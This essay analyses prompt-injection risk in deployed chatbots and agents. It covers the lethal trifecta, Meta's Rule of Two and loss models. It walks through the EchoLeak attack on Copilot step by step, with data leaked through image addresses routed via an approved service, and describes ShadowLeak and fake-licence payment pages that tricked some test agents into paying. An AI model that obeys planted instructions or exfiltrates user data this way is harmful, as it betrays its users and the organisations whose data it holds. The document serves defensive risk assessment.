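But suppose somebody finds wording that works 80% of the time and posts it online. The same 10,000 attempts then produce 8,000 successes, and the loss without human review is $4 million. The attempts succeed or fail together because copies of a chatbot have the same weaknesses and attackers share their methods.

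Two bots can have the same average loss but very different risks. If one loses about $25,000 every year and the other loses $4 million in one year out of 160 and nothing in the rest, both average about $25,000 a year. A test of the second bot in an ordinary year will find no successful attacks.

Even a small chance of a shared method can dominate the total. If the account-recovery bot has a 5% chance each year of meeting one, its expected loss is 0.95 × $25,000 + 0.05 × $4 million, or about $224,000. That is nine times the loss without the shared method, and it makes the $167,000 for reviewers look reasonable. A better investment might be an alarm that shuts down resets when their number jumps, because it limits how far the method can spread before anyone notices. (More people will also try a method once they hear that it works, so the 10,000 is probably too low for the bad year.)

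People who plant instructions on the web copy each other, or themselves. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorted about 15,400 planted instructions by wording and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. That figure overstates copying between people, since one site may repeat its instruction on a thousand pages. Better evidence of such copying is a single template that appeared on 1,018 hosts, though one owner may run many of them.

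### Ranking the deployments

The table applies these factors to six kinds of system.

| Deployment | Who can supply the input | What a successful attack can do | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that only answers | Anyone in the chat | Embarrass the firm, run up its computing bill | Mostly |
| Bot that commits money | Anyone in the chat | Give away discounts or refunds | Often, by cancelling |
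| Bot with power over accounts | Anyone in the chat | Hand over an account and its messages | The takeover, but not the disclosure |
| Automated verdict | The person being judged | Let a scam or a bad paper through | Only if somebody notices |
| Agent with private data and outside contact | Anyone whose text it reads | Send out files, pay strangers, delete data | Seldom |
| Vehicle | Anyone at the roadside | Cause a crash | Not if someone is hurt |

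Chatbots that only answer questions should rank lowest for potential loss, as long as their wrong answers would do little harm. Air Canada's chatbot, which only answered questions, cost the airline C$650.88 without anyone attacking it. A chatbot that gives advice about medicines should rank higher.

The operator of a bot that commits money can cap the possible loss in advance. If the checkout program rejects any discount above 10%, a user can't get 80% off by flattering the bot for an hour. The cap has to cover total losses as well as each transaction, because people can share a method that works and use it many times.

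Losses from automated verdicts are harder to rank because they spread over people who never dealt with the system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an advertisement checker approves a scam, 100,000 people see it, and one in a thousand spends $50. That one attack costs the public $5,000, ten times as much as a stolen account in the earlier example, and the platform may have earned money from the ad.

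Bots with power over accounts rank above all of these. Strangers can attack them as often as they like, the victims are third parties, and a stolen account often leads to other accounts. The operator at least knows which few actions are dangerous, so it can have a strict program check each one first.

General-purpose agents stand to lose more because nobody can write such a short list for them. Anyone can reach them, even without opening a chat, and their permissions vary from user to user.

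Vehicles are hard to rank on the same scale as the other deployments. A crash may kill someone, so the loss per successful attack is the highest in the table, but an attacker has to find a pattern that works on a particular car and put it up by the road. Most published stickers failed on production cars. However, some made one car miss the sign on every drive, which suggests that a working sticker could affect nearly every passing car with the same system. Most cars have a driver who can still stop, but a driverless fleet runs many copies of the same system without drivers, so its operator has good reason to prepare for such an attack even though one may never have happened.

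### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is most dangerous to its own user when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry data. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content telling the agent to fetch the private data and send it out.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal private data only if the agent reads content from outsiders, has access to the data, and can send it out. An agent that reads strangers' email and private files but can't contact anyone may give its user a distorted summary, but it can't send the files to the attacker. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders can't receive the attacker's instructions, and one without private data has nothing worth sending.

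People most easily overlook the outlet, which is the agent's ability to send data out. Even without an email tool, an agent can leak a password by requesting a web page, because the address can contain the password and the website's owner can read every address that visitors request. Loading a picture can leak it the same way, and so can a link that the user clicks.

By June 2025, Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which is easier to test than whether a model will follow injected instructions. Users who connect tools from several makers don't get this protection, because no single vendor sees the whole combination. One tool for the code-sharing site GitHub provided all three abilities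 by itself, since it could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes.

Willison also scorns products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He is right when attackers can easily try again, since ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of getting past such a filter at least once. But the filter would be adequate for the information bot.

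### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally

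If a task needs all three, the agent must not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the operator needs "another reliable means of validation".

Property C of Meta's rule is broader than Willison's outlet because it also covers agents that can do damage without sending anything out, such as one that reads web pages and can delete its user's files.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which would normally have all three properties. Its developer could drop A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, drop B by running it with no real data, or restrict C by having it write only to trusted recipients or show the user each draft first. Each version does less than the user probably wanted. For a web research assistant, Meta suggests dropping B by using a browser that holds none of the user's logins. A travel assistant needs both the web and the user's details,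 so Meta suggests that the user confirm every booking. The assistant may also visit only addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it composed itself, which keeps it from leaking data through web addresses.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files. Anything an attacker planted in what it read earlier could still make it mishandle the files, but it can't send them out.

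The rule's weak point is its exception for human approval, which Meta admits can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also protects third parties less well. A bot that emails strangers can still send them phishing messages even if it has no private data, and Meta lists spam among the problems the rule doesn't address.

Instagram's support assistant, which Meta announced within about two months of publishing the rule, had all three properties. The rule is sound, but the takeovers happened because the reliable validation it depends on, in this case an address check, was missing.

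### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of the trifecta is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Copilot could read an employee's email and any file the employee could open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account:

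1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business. It contains instructions for Copilot, but the attacker words them as a request to the human reader, and Microsoft's injection filter lets the message through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and puts the attacker's email into its prompt alongside internal documents.
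3. Copilot follows the planted instructions. It picks out sensitive details and includes them in the web address of a picture in its answer. A second filter should have removed outside links, but it didn't recognize the format the researchers used.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the picture automatically. It may contact only approved addresses, so the researchers route the request through an approved Microsoft service, which passes it on to the attacker.
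5. The attacker reads the details in the record of requests to their own server.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee clicks nothing, though it works only if the employee asks Copilot a suitable question. The email also contains an instruction not to mention the email in the answer. The employee might see only a picture that fails to load.

The researchers beat three defences one at a time. If each had independently stopped 80% of attacks, only 0.8% would have got past all three (0.2³). An attacker who can practise against each defence will succeed much more often.

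Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything, and disclosed it on June 11. It reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Its patches reportedly also let organisations stop Copilot from drawing on outside messages in some settings, which keeps out untrusted content but also excludes some useful email.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 on a standard scale, while it is rated 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database. Both scores measure the harm the flaw could have caused. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product, but this is true only of the researchers' own demonstration.

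A related attack called ShadowLeak would have been even harder to notice. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature can search the web and, if the user connects it, a Gmail inbox. Researchers sent an email with hidden instructions for Deep Research to find sensitive messages, add their contents to a web address and visit it. The feature runs on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request never crosses the victim's network, and a company that monitors its computers for leaks could miss it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

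### Coding agents and the three-dollar licence

Coding agents have the trifecta almost by nature because they read documentation and other people's code, have access to their user's passwords and unpublished programs, and run commands on a computer with an internet connection. Meta suggests that a fast internal coding agent filter everything it reads by author. That might suit a large company, but most programmers want an agent that can look things up.

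In a 2025 demonstration that Willison describes, the security company PromptArmor put instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a technical guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used its browser to send them out.

By the summer of 2026, somebody was trying a simpler theft on real coding agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step to get a licence key and clear an error message, but anyone who paid received a fake key. The owner repeated the claim about the payment in the data that describes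 the page to search engines, which some agents may treat as more reliable than ordinary text.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and no real money, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four have newer successors. Zscaler gives no success rates, so how often each model would have paid is unknown.

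In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker says the payments of $1 to $5 might be kept small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. The thief would take less from each successful attack but could make more attempts before being discovered. A limit on each payment does not prevent these thefts. Allowing the agent to pay only recipients its user has already approved would prevent them, and Banker recommends human approval for every payment.

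The thief also used the visible page to ask human developers for the money, so the fraud didn't depend on AI. There is no proof that any real agent paid. The thief's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none matched the amount on the website, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier scams.

### Pages found and losses proved

Headlines often omit that distinction. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted "in financial losses". The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler claims "measurable real-world impact", but it measured how test agents behaved with pretend money.

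Several groups searched the live web for planted instructions in 2026, and they agree that these exist but are rare. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* checked 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Its method could find only known English phrasings on openly accessible pages, so the true number is higher.

The largest group of people who planted the instructions wanted AI systems to produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers, and many others wanted to keep their writing or personal details away from AI companies. Only 13 of the roughly 15,400 instructions were written to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. When the researchers had models summarize a sample of the pages, closed commercial models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials. The researchers didn't test complete agents, which might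 do better or worse.

Google searched Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied the 1.2 billion addresses, and published its results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away, including a page that sends endless text to any agent that opens it. The few attempts at data theft looked amateurish, and Google saw little sign that criminals had adopted the methods researchers published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give page counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000.

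Security companies describe similar pages in more alarming terms. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* presents twelve cases, including an order to buy running shoes and another to send $5,000 through PayPal. It rates them from low to critical by what each page's author seems to have wanted, because it has little information about which ones worked. An order to wipe a computer is therefore "critical" even if no agent would obey it. Irrelevant output was the most common aim, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Google also saw orders to delete files, but judged the example it published unlikely to succeed.

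Sewani lists ten live sites and concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he reports no victims or losses. The ten include one with a hidden request for a poem about corn and another with a request to scatter the word "cows" through any summary. Several sites share wording, which Sewani reads as a sign of organized tooling. A simpler explanation is that bloggers copied a joke from each other.

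The lists also overlap. The $5,000 PayPal instruction appears in both Sewani's and Unit 42's, and the running-shoe page appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's, so adding up the reports would count some pages twice. Zscaler links the running-shoe page and several other fraudulent sites to the same GitHub account as the fake Python library, which is the surveys' best evidence of a persistent criminal.

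All three companies sell protection against such pages. Their evidence is still useful because they publish the addresses and hidden text for others to check, but readers have reason to discount words like "weaponized" until someone finds a victim.

### The objection that ordinary crime costs more

A sceptical security manager could argue that prompt injection is a distraction from attacks that already cause large losses. The FBI's complaint centre recorded over $16 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024. About $2.8 billion of that came from business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. Criminals also exploit ordinary software flaws. In 2023, they used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data on tens of millions of people from more than 2,000 organisations.

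No comparable harm from prompt injection has been documented. Microsoft knows of no customer who lost data through EchoLeak, and none of the web surveys identified an agent that paid a thief. The largest proven harm in this area is the Instagram takeovers, and if Meta's account is correct, an ordinary bug caused them. For a firm with a limited budget, a second login factor and a working address check will probably prevent more harm this year than an injection detector.

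The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, partly because injection losses are hard to count. A bank notices a missing million, but a company that lost documents through something like ShadowLeak might have no record of it. Web surveys count planted pages, not victims, and they don't cover private email, the channel EchoLeak used. The absence of known victims is therefore decent evidence against large thefts of money, but much weaker evidence against theft of information.

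The totals also come from years in which few AI systems could pay, send or delete anything. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to automate the work. That forecast comes from a company that sells AI and security products, but the model of loss also implies that worldwide annual fraud losses are a poor guide to what a single firm could lose through its new email agent. That depends on what the firm has connected the agent to.
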